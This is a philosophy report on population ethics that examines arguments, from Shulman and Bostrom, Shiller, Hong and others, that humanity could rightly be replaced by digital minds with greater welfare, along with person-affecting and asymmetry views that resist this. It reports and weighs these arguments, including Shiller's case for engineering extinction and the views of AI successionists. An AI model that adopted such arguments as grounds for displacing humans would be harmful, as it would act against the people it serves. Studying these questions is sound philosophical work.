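# Ethical views that resist replacing humanity with AI minds capable of greater welfare

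## What is the argument for replacing humanity with happier digital minds?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different individuals, or different numbers of individuals, come to exist. Its standard questions are about human beings, such as whether a very large population with modest lives is better than a small one that flourishes, or whether a couple has any reason to have a child merely because the child would be happy. More recently, philosophers have asked the same questions about digital minds, which are conscious minds that run on computers. Digital minds might have far better lives than humans do, and many of them might be able to live on the resources that one human life consumes. If either is true, some familiar moral principles imply that a future of digital minds would be better than a human one. In this report, "replacement" means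 that humanity comes to an end and its resources pass to digital minds.

In this debate, welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, normally counting the whole life. A being's welfare capacity is how high and how low its welfare could be, given the kind of being it is, so a being with a large capacity may still have a miserable life. The simplest principle that favours replacement is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. Classical utilitarians accept the total view and add that we ought always to bring about the best outcome we can.

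### From the utility monster to digital minds

In 1974 Robert Nozick introduced the utility monster as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains far more welfare from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Anyone who wants to maximize total welfare must therefore give it everything, until all of humanity is, in Nozick's phrase, "sacrificed in the monster's maw". In 1984 Derek Parfit accepted that it is hard to imagine such a creature, with a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life. But he pointed out that a large enough population, which is easier to imagine, would raise the same problem.

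Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that computing could turn the utility monster from a thought experiment into a practical prospect. They consider the word "monster" insulting, so they use "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more welfare from the same resources than a human does. They distinguish this from a "super-patient", whose interests would count for more than ours because it had a higher moral status. The argument for replacement doesn't need super-patients, since it is enough that digital minds have the same moral status as humans and get more welfare from the resources they use.

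Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes to superhuman welfare, which support two different arguments. The argument from intensity assumes that each digital mind would have a much better life than any human. The argument from numbers assumes only that the same resources can support many more digital minds than humans, even if each is no happier than we are.

| Route | Where the advantage comes from | Argument it supports |
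|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Anyone with spare hardware can copy a finished mind | Numbers |
| Cost of living | Computing power may cost less than a human body's upkeep | Numbers |
| Subjective speed | Fast hardware packs more experienced time into a calendar year | Intensity |
| Hedonic skew | Designers leave out boredom, tolerance and much of pain | Intensity |
| Hedonic range | The mind feels pleasures beyond what a human brain can produce | Intensity |
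| Inexpensive preferences | The mind wants things that cost next to nothing | Mostly numbers |
| Preference strength | The mind wants things more strongly than a human can | Intensity |
| Objective goods and flourishing | The mind reaches superhuman knowledge, virtue or achievement | Intensity |
| Mind scale | Designers pick the size of mind that yields most welfare per unit of resources | Either |

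David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, complains that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the two arguments. They define a super-beneficiary by how efficiently an individual turns resources into its own welfare, but the first item on their list is the ease of copying software. A large population is not evidence that any one member, or the population as a whole, uses resources efficiently. A billion minds that each drew a town's worth of electricity would produce a great deal of welfare, but wastefully. Mathers allows that the passage on copying may just be in the wrong place.

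The complaint is fair, but it does little to weaken the argument from numbers, because cheap upkeep can support that argument where fast copying can't. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. The figure is only an illustration, though, and Mathers notes that they offer little evidence for cheap upkeep beyond the expectation that hardware prices will keep falling.

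The case is weaker for several of the ways digital minds might have more intense experiences. Running a mind faster takes more hardware, at first almost in proportion to the gain in speed, so speeding minds up largely means running one fast mind in place of many slow ones. Each life gets richer, but the total welfare from the same hardware barely changes. The argument that digital minds could have a wider hedonic range rests on a guess about evolution. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal or mating matters as much to its reproduction, so natural selection may have favoured pains more intense than any pleasure. If so, an engineer could design minds whose pleasures are as intense as their pains, or more intense.

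Mathers doubts that the maximum intensity of pleasure varies between minds. He thinks one of the best answers to the problem of comparing feelings across individuals implies that every mind's best pleasure is equally intense. A commenter on his post replied that one could copy a human brain digitally and then alter it step by step to heighten its experiences. The commenter added that the ratio of worst pain to best pleasure may differ between individuals. Mathers conceded that this second point probably defeats his way of putting minds on a common scale, at least in its simple form.

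Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge a related difficulty with strong preferences. In standard decision theory, the strength of a preference has meaning only relative to the same agent's other preferences. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a hundred leaves its choices unchanged, so the claim that a digital mind's preference is a hundred times stronger than a human's needs some further basis. Easily satisfied preferences are simpler to arrange. A designer could build a mind that wants a certain red button pressed at least once, and then press it. It is unclear whether satisfying such a wish would benefit the mind, and some philosophers count only reasonable preferences towards welfare.

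If a mind's welfare grows more slowly with size than the resources needed to build it, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most total welfare. If welfare grows faster, a few giant minds would. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best size turned out to be that of a human mind.

### What experts expect

People who study the question seem to expect digital welfare to come more from the number of digital minds than from the intensity of their experiences. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 digital-minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers, forecasters and others in February and March 2025. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 50% chance that one will be created by 2050. Respondents also estimated how long it would take for the combined welfare capacity of all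 digital minds to match that of various human populations, assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. Answers varied widely, and the mean for a trillion humans was about 498 years even excluding respondents who answered "never".

They also asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was zero, and the median was 7.5%. A mind with a hundred times human capacity would fall below that threshold, so even respondents who answered zero could still expect digital minds to have much better lives than ours.

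Capacity for welfare is also different from actual welfare. The median forecast for digital minds' net welfare was five on a seven-point scale where four is neutral, and a fifth of those who answered expected it to be negative. Some participants questioned whether it makes sense to add up welfare capacities at all. Caviola and Saad also warn that they recruited largely through networks of people already interested in digital minds, who probably think the subject is more pressing than other experts do.

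### Shiller's argument for artificial replacement

Derek Shiller goes further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) and argues outright for ending humanity, without relying on the total view. He assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, so that they can fall in love, suffer self-doubt and feel joy. He also assumes that we could fairly easily leave out what spoils human lives, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy. His argument then goes roughly as follows.

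1. We should not improve our own welfare at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects who will exist.
2. If so, we should also greatly improve the welfare of future generations where the cost to us is comparatively low, again even if our choice affects who will exist.
3. Artificial creatures could have much better lives than human beings, and make more efficient use of resources.
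4. Resources are finite, so sustaining human beings means sustaining fewer of these creatures.
5. We could hand over to them at a comparatively low cost to ourselves.
6. Therefore, once we can design such creatures, we should engineer humanity's extinction and devote the resources to them.

The argument depends mostly on the step from not harming the future to benefiting it. Shiller uses the example of global warming. The people who will suffer most from present emissions would never have been born under different policies. If their lives are worth living, we cannot easily say that we made them worse off. Most of us still think it is wrong to enrich ourselves in this way. Shiller infers that it must be wrong because we are choosing a lower level of welfare over a higher one, whoever the future people turn out to be. If so, declining to choose a still higher level seems wrong for the same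 reason.

He considers the reply that doing harm is worse than allowing a worse outcome, but finds the distinction suspect. He adds that nearly every large policy does some good and some damage in the distant future, so if only the damage counted, we could hardly do anything.

Shiller imagines a gradual extinction without force or suicide, in which each human generation is smaller than the last and the final one enjoys the company of its artificial progeny. He claims that replacement would be the "good and decent thing" to do, though not a strict obligation, and he grants that people may still have a right to bear natural children. His premise that replacement would require little sacrifice is open to doubt, because many people care a great deal about humanity continuing after them. Shiller treats this attachment as a bias, but someone who treats it as an interest of the living will think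 the sacrifice much greater.

Shiller also answers the suggestion that we should improve human beings instead. He thinks it would probably be easier to design good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that weren't built for easy repair. Even if medicine made human lives as good as artificial ones, human bodies would still need food and space that could sustain more digital minds. This second reply no longer uses the argument from intensity and relies only on the number of minds.

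### Beneficent Replacement

The simplest version of the argument comes from Frank Hong, a philosopher who wants to resist its conclusion. Its key principle, which he calls Beneficent Replacement, is that any population becomes better if a happy human being in it is replaced by ten digital minds, each with a hundred times that person's welfare, and everyone else stays as they were.

If the human's welfare is 1 and each of the ten digital minds has a welfare of 100, the digital minds have a total of 1,000 while using the same resources as the human. This 1,000-to-1 ratio combines a factor of ten from numbers with a factor of a hundred from intensity. On the total view, either factor alone would favor the digital minds, since ten of them no happier than the human would have a total welfare of 10, and a single one with a welfare of 100 would also exceed the human's 1.

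Now imagine that all available resources support 100 happy humans, and make the exchange one person at a time. After *k* exchanges, 100 − *k* humans remain alongside 10*k* digital minds, and total welfare is

(100 − *k*) + 1,000*k* = 100 + 999*k*.

The total starts at 100, rises to 1,099 with the first exchange and reaches 100,000 with the last. If each population is better than the one before it, and if "better than" is transitive (when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then the all-digital world is better than the all-human world and every mixture in between. The last exchange ends humanity, but it adds 999 to the total, just as each of the other ninety-nine does.

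Because the principle covers every population, a single exception refutes it. A critic could accept the first ninety-nine exchanges and object only to the hundredth, but that would save only one human being, alongside 990 digital minds. Hong himself blocks the argument by giving weight to the welfare of whole groups. The principle also compares populations without saying how we may get from one to the next, so killing someone to make room for ten happier minds might violate that person's rights even if the resulting population were better.

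### Who holds the conclusion, and who attacks it

Some people in and around the AI industry welcome replacement. Sigal Samuel calls them AI successionists, people who regard AI as our rightful heir even if that means human extinction. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Samuel describes attending a September 2025 symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor" to humanity, where the audience included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The organiser, Daniel Faggella, argued that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that if AI can spread it further than we can, with kinds of bliss we could never imagine, we should let it. Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". The first point does not rebut Faggella's argument, since a digital mind's bliss would be valuable to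 that mind, and the second is an appeal to partiality.

Torres (2026) objects in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label hides a related group who reject newly built successors but hope that transformed or uploaded human descendants will replace our species.

Not all successionists argue from welfare. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks distinguishes utilitarians from accelerationists, who value intelligence, complexity and the use of energy, and who tend to think that the fitter species ought to win. Welfare ethics has little bearing on the accelerationists' view. Hendrycks cites estimates by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that roughly 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AIs will be morally better than humans, and 5% because they think AIs will be fitter. These estimates are one observer's impressions, so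 they are weak evidence. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, also thinks that the believers are few but that they hold very influential positions.

Hendrycks regards the utilitarians as the greater danger, and he criticises Shulman and Bostrom among others. They write that a simple utilitarian would have to give everything to super-beneficiaries that already exist and let humanity perish, but they favour a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. They suggest it might be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because a digital economy would be so rich. Hendrycks answers that the tiny human share shows their priorities. He concedes that perhaps none of the influential employees he names would endorse extinction,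 but he fears they would accept a risk of it for the sake of a happier cosmos. He recommends "eigenism" instead, a theory that gives more weight to those with whom one is more closely connected. In November 2026 Connor Williams, in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, made a similar charge against effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited means.

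Members of that movement had already replied to Hendrycks in an online discussion. One pointed out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would pursue those goals rather than anyone's welfare, so anyone who hopes for blissful successors still needs to solve AI alignment. A utilitarian might also support human survival because they doubt that AIs will have good lives, or any welfare at all. The most pointed reply was that Hendrycks considers impartiality mistaken because he dislikes its implications, and that slave owners would have disliked its implications too.

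That reply has force. Revulsion at a conclusion is some evidence against the premises, but it does not identify the faulty one.

### Four steps a critic can deny

This section assumes, for the sake of argument, that digital minds would be conscious and that welfare capacity grows with cognitive power. Both claims are contestable. For example, some of Caviola and Saad's respondents suspected that greater intelligence makes a mind better at distinguishing between states without giving it much more capacity for joy. But as Shiller observes, a sceptic who relies on denying machine consciousness leaves the moral question unanswered, and a better science of mind could undermine that denial. Given both assumptions, the argument from the running example to replacement has four steps.

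1. Capacity yields welfare: ten minds that could each reach a welfare of 100 will reach it, on the same scale that puts a happy human at 1. Philosophers who measure welfare against what is normal, possible or fitting for a being's own kind deny this, because a digital mind may need all its extra powers just to do as well, for its kind, as a happy human does for ours.
2. Welfare counts equally whoever has it. Defenders of partiality to humanity deny this and give human interests extra weight.
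3. Welfare adds up across individuals, and the larger sum makes the better outcome. Opponents of aggregation deny that many weaker claims can outweigh a stronger one, while believers in critical levels, in the value of variety or in humanity's irreplaceable worth deny that the plain sum settles which outcome is better.
4. A better outcome gives us a reason to create the minds in it. People with person-affecting views, who think welfare matters only or mainly through making particular individuals better or worse off, deny this, or deny that the outcome is better at all, because a mind that never exists misses nothing.

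An objection can defeat one of the two arguments without answering the other. Suppose a critic shows that each of the ten digital minds, measured by the standard of its kind, fares no better than the human. The score falls from 1,000 against 1 to 10 against 1, but the argument from numbers still works. If the critic instead refuses to add up claims across individuals, the number of digital minds no longer matters, but each of them still stands to have a hundred times what the human has. Person-affecting views answer both arguments, because if nobody gains by being created, it makes no difference how many minds we could create or how happy they would be.

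## Is there any moral reason to create minds happier than ours?

The claim that nobody gains by coming into existence began as a defence of utilitarianism. Critics had complained that utilitarians must have as many children as they can, so long as each child would be more happy than miserable. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) replied that Bentham and Mill wanted everyone to be as happy as possible, not as much happiness as possible. This means only that anyone who exists should be as happy as possible. A couple who stay childless don't break this rule, because they have left no child less happy than it could have been.

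Narveson illustrates the critics' mistake with an imaginary country, Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon rise because the country is about to annex a city of extremely happy Martians. The average goes up, but no Fervian who heard the announcement becomes happier. An argument for having a child because the child would be happy goes wrong in the same way. Apart from side effects on other people, the existing population is no happier than before, and neither is the child, because "happier" compares two states and the child has only one.

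J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, wrote that he couldn't help preferring a universe with two million happy beings to one with a million who were just as happy. Narveson calls this a matter of taste. He says our duty to keep our promises doesn't mean we should make as many as possible.

He later summed up the idea in a slogan, which Broome (2005) quotes: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and thinks it is the most common view on the matter. In the running example, the ten digital minds would have splendid lives, but if we never create them, nobody misses out.

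Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* treats the dispute as one about what form a principle of beneficence should take. An "impersonal" principle holds that we ought to increase happiness, while a "person-affecting" principle holds that it is better to do what affects people for the better. Person-affecting principles appeal partly because they require less sacrifice from people now alive. Pummer observes in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* that total utilitarianism could require us to let enormous burdens fall on everyone now alive to fill the far future with happy people.

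### Strong and weak views, and whose welfare counts

Hong (2024) distinguishes strong and weak person-affecting views in *Group prioritarianism*. On a strong view, one world is better or worse than another only if some person is better or worse off in it. On a weak view, that condition applies to only one important dimension of value, so a world that is better for nobody can still be better overall, for instance because it contains more welfare.

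The views also differ over whose welfare counts. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, distinguishes them by whom they treat as "extra", meaning people whose welfare doesn't matter in the ordinary way. For presentists, extra people are those who don't yet exist, while for necessitarians they are those whose existence depends on our choice. If a company will launch a digital mind next year whatever we do, necessitarians count its welfare now but presentists don't.

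A third option is to exclude only people who will never exist, but then whether a mind counts depends on the decision we are trying to make. *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* describes how this can become circular. Suppose we could create a person who would be miserable. Until we decide to create them, they are merely possible and don't count, so creating them is permissible. Once we decide to, they are a future person whose misery counts, so we ought not to create them. If we then change our minds, they stop counting, and creating them is permissible again.

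To see how the main versions apply to replacement, suppose 100 people are alive, each with a lifetime welfare of 1. The resources they leave behind could support either 100 human successors or 1,000 digital ones. Suppose also that if these people have no children, it is by their own choice and leaves them no worse off.

| Future | Living generation | Successors | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
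| Humanity continues | 100 people at 1 | 100 humans at 1 | 200 |
| Digital minds replace us | 100 people at 1 | 1,000 digital minds at 100 | 100,100 |
| Nobody follows | 100 people at 1 | None | 100 |

On the total view, the digital future is about 500 times as good as the human one. Presentists and necessitarians count only the living generation here, and its members' lives go equally well in all three futures. On either view, welfare therefore gives us no reason to choose the digital future over the human one, or either of these over the empty one.

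### Why the futures are incomparable rather than equal

Hong argues that someone with a strong view can't conclude that the three futures are equally good, though that conclusion would be natural. The argument compares three populations. The first is the original 100 humans. The second is the population after one exchange, which has 99 humans and ten digital minds at welfare 100, one of them called Super Siri. The third is the same as the second except that Super Siri's welfare is 10,000.

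1. The third population is better than the second, because Super Siri is better off and nobody is worse off.
2. Suppose that the second is exactly as good as the first.
3. Then the third must be better than the first, since whatever is better than one of two equally good things is better than the other.
4. But nobody is better off in the third than in the first. The 99 shared humans fare the same, and Super Siri doesn't exist in the first, so there is no welfare level there to compare hers with.
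5. On a strong view, the third therefore can't be better than the first, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

The second population isn't better or worse than the first either, because nobody is better or worse off in it. If it isn't better, worse or equally good, the two must be incomparable. This differs from a tie, which a small improvement on one side would break. Even a hundredfold improvement in Super Siri's life would leave the two populations incomparable, so a strong view can resist the argument from intensity as well as the argument from numbers.

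Hong's argument assumes that the ranking of two populations doesn't depend on which other options are available. A necessitarian could reject that assumption. On their view, Super Siri's welfare counts when the choice is only between the second and third populations, because she exists in both, but not when the first population is also an option. A presentist could instead reject step 1 because Super Siri doesn't exist yet, but would then have to say that it doesn't matter which of her two possible lives she gets. Both replies have drawbacks, and a strong view seems better off accepting Hong's conclusion.

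He names Ralf Bader as a defender of a similar position. In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, Bader argues that impersonal utilitarians treat people as containers for happiness. They want a happy person to exist because that would make the world better, not because it would be better for that person. Bader also denies that existence can be better for someone than non-existence, because comparing two lives requires two lives, and a life that nobody lives has no features that could make it good or bad. He concludes that only populations of the same size can be compared, and that the one with the greater total welfare is better, whoever its members are.

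Bader's rule blocks Hong's exchange because that exchange replaces each human with ten digital minds, but the rule allows a one-for-one exchange. Suppose the 100 human successors are replaced by 100 digital minds, rather than 1,000, and each digital mind has a welfare of 100. The two populations are then the same size, so the digital one is better, by 10,100 to 200 in total welfare, including the living generation. Bader's view therefore blocks the argument from numbers, but not the argument from intensity when the populations are the same size.

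Bader's view can't rank two outcomes that contain different numbers of people. As Hong points out, this means Bader can't say that a world improves when we add a person and also make everyone else happier. He also can't say that it gets worse when we add a person and make everyone else miserable, so his view offers humans little protection in these cases. *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023) lists such widespread incomparability among the standard problems for person-affecting views. Almost any large policy changes how many people will ever live, so Bader's rule would rarely rank the outcomes we face.

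Hong is dissatisfied with strong views because even the best versions don't imply that replacement would be bad. If creating a happy digital mind doesn't make the world better, creating a happy human doesn't either, so these views give us no reason to prefer human successors.

### What this costs humanity

Narveson accepted the consequence. He held that, on utilitarian grounds, a universe with people in it would not be morally better than one without. We might prefer the universe with people, but he thought this was no more a moral preference than Smart's.

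Thornley describes a case, suggested by a referee, that makes person-affecting views hard to accept. Everyone now alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no future generations unless I scratch my finger, which hurts slightly. On "hard" person-affecting views, we may never make people who will exist anyway worse off to create happy people, so I must not scratch my finger. On "soft" views, I may scratch it if the future lives would be good enough. Neither kind of view ever requires me to scratch it, however numerous and happy the future generations would be, and that seems wrong to most people.

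Chappell and colleagues have a similar complaint. They think that a universe full of flourishing lives is obviously better than a barren rock, and that any view that doesn't imply this is too nihilistic to take seriously.

These objections concern only what we owe future people for their own sake. Someone with a strong view may still think that living people have an interest in humanity's survival, or that humanity has value of its own. The finger case deliberately excludes these reasons. This is a fair way to test the view, but it makes the view's defenders look more hostile to human survival than they need to be.

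### The non-identity problem

Even if we are sure that somebody will follow us, many of our choices affect which people will exist as well as how well off they will be. This creates another puzzle, which Parfit called the non-identity problem. Hong illustrates it with a choice between conserving and exploiting the environment. The numbers are levels of welfare, and a dash means that the population never exists.

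| Choice | Present population | Future population A | Future population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 100 | – | 100 |
| Exploit | 110 | 50 | – |

Most of us think we ought to conserve, but on a strong view exploiting is not worse, because it is worse for nobody in the future. If we exploit, population A has lives worth living that it would not otherwise have had, and population B never exists. Exploiting may even be better on this view, because the present population gains 10.

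Shiller's example of global warming has the same structure, since different climate policies lead to different people being born. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that on a strict person-affecting view we have no moral reason to reduce the harm of climate change to future generations, and may have a reason not to if doing so would make us worse off. They add that if creating super-beneficiaries would harm humans alive today, a strict view gives us a duty not to create them, but presumably gives us no such duty if the harm would fall on later generations, whose membership depends on our choice. A strict view therefore removes the moral reason to create happier minds, but also much of the protection that future humans might have had against them.

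Someone with a weak view can say that we ought to conserve because the world would contain more welfare, which counts separately from whether any particular person would be better off. The problem is that replacement also creates more welfare. A simple weak view might count the welfare of extra people at some fraction of its full value. In Hong's case, if we read the figures as group totals, the present population loses 10 by conserving and the future gains 50. Conserving is then better only if the fraction is greater than one fifth.

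Across the three futures, the digital successors have 99,900 more welfare than the human ones. The same fraction of this, one fifth, is 19,980, while the living generation's total welfare is only 100. A weak view that barely solves Hong's case would therefore favour replacement even if the living lost all their welfare.

A theorist could avoid this result by capping how much the welfare of extra people can count in total. But if both possible future populations were large enough to reach the cap, we would again have no reason to conserve for the sake of the better-off one.

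Another way to solve the non-identity problem is to take what Thornley calls a wide view. A narrow view counts both possible future populations as extra because they consist of different people. On a wide view, we pair up as many of their members as possible and treat each pair almost as if it were a single person who could be better or worse off. We then have to conserve, because in each pair, the person who would exist if we conserved would be better off.

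Wide views support the argument from intensity for replacing humanity, but not the argument from numbers. Suppose we pair each of the 100 human successors with one of the 1,000 digital minds. In each pair the digital mind does better by 99, so we ought to prefer it. The remaining 900 digital minds are extra and provide no further reason. If the digital minds had a welfare of only 1 each, the same as each human, we would have no reason to replace humanity. A defender of a wide view could insist on pairing humans only with other humans, but would then need to explain why it matters whether the successor is a different kind of being when it doesn't matter whether it is a different individual.

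Arrhenius similarly argues in *The Person Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People* that any person-affecting principle that really differs from older theories such as utilitarianism has implausible consequences of its own. Replacement seems to support his argument, since the versions that explain why we should conserve the environment for future people also tend to favour happier successors.

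### Minds that might suffer

So far we have considered only happy digital minds. Most people who doubt that we have a reason to create happy people are sure that we have a reason not to create miserable ones. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, calls this combination the procreation asymmetry. On this view, we have a strong moral reason not to create someone if we can foresee that their life would not be worth living, but foreseeing that it would be worth living does not by itself give us a moral reason to create them.

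*A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits Narveson with first formulating the asymmetry, which he explained by the logic of duties. If we have a duty to relieve anyone's suffering, we comply when we relieve the suffering or when nobody suffers, so we can break the duty only if a sufferer exists. Parents who knowingly have a child in incurable pain break it, but a childless couple can't break a duty to make their children happy.

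Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, develops this into a general theory. He thinks philosophers have failed to explain the asymmetry because they tacitly treat well-being as something to promote, so that more is always better. On his account, our reasons to confer well-being on people are conditional on their existence. We have reason to make it true that *if* a digital mind exists, its life goes well. This is true whether we create a happy mind or none at all, and false only if we create a miserable one. We therefore have a reason not to create the miserable mind, but no reason to create the happy one rather than none.

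Like Narveson, Frick compares our reasons to make people happy with our reasons to keep promises. We have reason to keep a promise we have made, but no reason to make one just so that we can keep it. Whether this supports the asymmetry depends on how closely happiness resembles a kept promise. Keeping a promise meets a demand that the promise created, and it's not obvious that more kept promises make the world better. A joyful life seems good in a way that doesn't depend on meeting a demand, so a critic can accept Frick's account of promises and still think that happiness is different.

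*Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that Frick introduces "state-regarding reasons" as reasons to bring valuable things into existence, but later uses the term in a different sense. The objection matters because someone can care about happy people for their own sake, rather than as containers for happiness, and still think we have reason to create more of them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find his account more plausible than earlier ones, but they too criticise its explanation of the asymmetry.

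Frick also wants his theory to solve the non-identity problem. Any solution has to give us a reason to create the happier of two possible people, given that we will create one of them. Without some further restriction, that reason would also apply to digital successors. We would have no reason to ensure that anyone succeeds us, but if someone will, we should prefer happier successors. Frick argues elsewhere that humanity's survival has value in itself, and he could appeal to that value here, but conditional reasons alone wouldn't favour humans.

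The asymmetry matters a lot when we are unsure how digital lives will go. Suppose each of the 1,000 digital minds has a 99% chance of a welfare of 100 and a 1% chance of −100. On the total view, their expected total is 98,000. On the simplest asymmetric view, only the bad lives count, so the expected total is −1,000. If 100 human successors faced the same odds with a welfare of 1 or −1, their expected total on the asymmetric view would be −1. The greater capacity for welfare that made digital minds attractive therefore counts heavily against creating them on the asymmetric view, because it includes a greater capacity for misery.

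Chappell and colleagues describe a world in which nearly everyone has an excellent life but a few people have a rare disease that makes life not worth living. On the simple asymmetry, an empty world would be better, because even a few miserable lives make the total worse than nothing. Nobody expects a human future without any miserable lives, so this view counts against human successors as well as digital ones, though much less strongly.

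Some asymmetric views allow good lives to compensate for bad ones. All but the strictest of those Thornley describes permit us to create a mixture of happy and miserable people if the happy ones are happy enough, but never require us to. Shulman and Bostrom mention a version that requires us to keep the future's net welfare above zero. If we expected a lot of future suffering, that version could require us to create happy super-beneficiaries to offset it.

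If existence can't be better for someone than non-existence, it is also hard to see how it could be worse, and so why misery should count against creating someone. Chappell and colleagues suggest that a life of unrelenting suffering can be bad for the person who lives it without being worse for them than non-existence. But then a happy life can be good for the person in the same sense, and we seem to have a reason to create it.

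Bader resists this last step, arguing that the goodness of an option gives us a reason to choose it only if we can compare it with the goodness of the alternative, and non-existence has none. If he is right, though, the badness of a miserable life gives us no reason to avoid creating it either. Indeed, on his ranking, a world with an extra miserable mind is incomparable with the same world without it. A defender of the asymmetry needs to explain why badness works differently from goodness, which Frick aims to do with his theory.

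### When one mind becomes two

In his own objection, Thornley uses cases of fission, in which one person divides into two, to argue that person-affecting views lose their apparent advantages over impersonal ones. This objection doesn't depend on intuitions about extinction or climate change.

Suppose surgeons could divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness would continue in both. Thornley compares several outcomes. In those where Anna is split, her figure covers her life up to the split.

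| Outcome | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Split | 80 | – | – |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

The question for a person-affecting theorist is whether Lefty and Righty are extra people. Thornley considers six answers.

The first possibility is that Lefty and Righty are both extra people. Then only Anna counts, and a hard view requires us to choose No Split over Split A, because she gets 80 rather than 70. Yet Split A seems better for Anna. If only Lefty survived the operation, Anna would continue into a wonderful further life, and it is hard to see how Righty also surviving could make the outcome bad for her. The hard view would therefore forbid something good for everyone involved, even though it was supposed to be about what is good for people.

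The second answer is that only Lefty is extra, and the third is that only Righty is. But the two halves of the brain could be alike in every relevant way, so either answer would be arbitrary.

According to the fourth answer, Lefty and Righty are each half-extra, and according to the fifth, one of them is extra but it is indeterminate which. Either way, it seems natural to count each one's welfare at half its value. Split C then scores 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than the 80 of No Split. But Split B seems better for Anna than No Split, since she would have 10 and then continue as Lefty with 90, and Righty's additional life doesn't harm her. Split C seems better for her than Split B, because it is more equal and has a higher total. So Split C is better for Anna than No Split, and the half-weight rule is wrong about this case.

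That leaves the sixth answer, that neither is extra and both count in full. Thornley thinks this is the only answer faithful to the spirit of a person-affecting view. But if we add up welfare in the usual way, it leads to conclusions much like those that drove people away from total utilitarianism. We ought to create happy branches of existing people, other things being equal. With enough branches, we would have to divide people with wonderful lives into vast numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living. We might have to create a happy new branch of one person instead of relieving another person's suffering. And if humans reproduced by dividing, the present generation might have to give up nearly everything that makes life good in exchange for a less than one-in-a-million chance of securing a long future.

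A person-affecting theorist could reply in several ways, one of which is to deny that Lefty and Righty are new people. On David Lewis's account of fission, both existed before the split and shared Anna's body. Thornley answers that, on the standard version of this account, Righty still doesn't exist if there is no split. On a revised version, both exist whether or not there is a split, but then replacing one life at −100 with two at −99 would be better for both, even though it nearly doubles the suffering.

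Another reply is that Anna should have a fixed amount of concern to divide between her successors. But suppose Lefty alone would have a welfare of −100, and Anna could instead arrange for Lefty to have −180 and Righty −10. If she divides her concern equally, she should prefer the second arrangement because its average is −95, even though it seems clearly worse for her.

A theorist could also blame the bad results on the rules for adding up welfare or dealing with small probabilities. Thornley agrees that different rules would avoid some of these results, but points out that someone with an impersonal view could adopt those rules too.

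The most promising reply is that the conclusions are less troubling in cases of fission because the people who divide benefit from it, which is what matters on a person-affecting view. Thornley replies that this is no comfort to the other person whose suffering we fail to relieve. He says he has no further arguments about sacrificing the present for a tiny chance of a long future, but finds the two versions about equally implausible. The defender's position seems reasonable here. A small chance of a great benefit may be a bad gamble, but gambling on my own behalf is different from making a sacrifice for someone who would otherwise never exist.

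Even if Thornley is right, he hasn't shown that we have a reason to create digital minds from scratch, since those minds would not be continuations of anyone. But fission may be practically possible for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that it is unclear whether an exact copy of a mind would be a new person or another instance of the original. Suppose that a living human with a welfare of 1 could continue as ten digital branches, each with a welfare of 100, and that the change preserved everything that matters in survival. Thornley's sixth answer counts the branches in full, so a theorist who adds up their welfare compares 1,000 with 1, as on the total view. A person-affecting theorist can accept this because the human would benefit from the change. But the person-affecting view would then provide no objection to a future without biological humans, as long as the digital minds in it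 had branched off from us.

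## How do person-affecting views treat people alive now and digital minds already created?

Person-affecting views give humans much less protection against happy digital minds after those minds are created than before. On these views, a mind that is never created misses nothing, but an existing one can gain or lose like anyone else. Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, the complications due to person-affecting principles "drop away".

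Suppose a company has built the ten digital minds of the running example but has only enough electricity to keep either them or one human alive. If kept alive, the human would have a future welfare of 1 and each digital mind would have 100. All eleven already exist whatever we decide, so none of them is "extra" on any version of the view. A person-affecting theorist who adds up gains and losses will therefore favour the digital minds by 1,000 to 1, as the total view does. Before the company built them, the same theorist might have seen no reason to create them.

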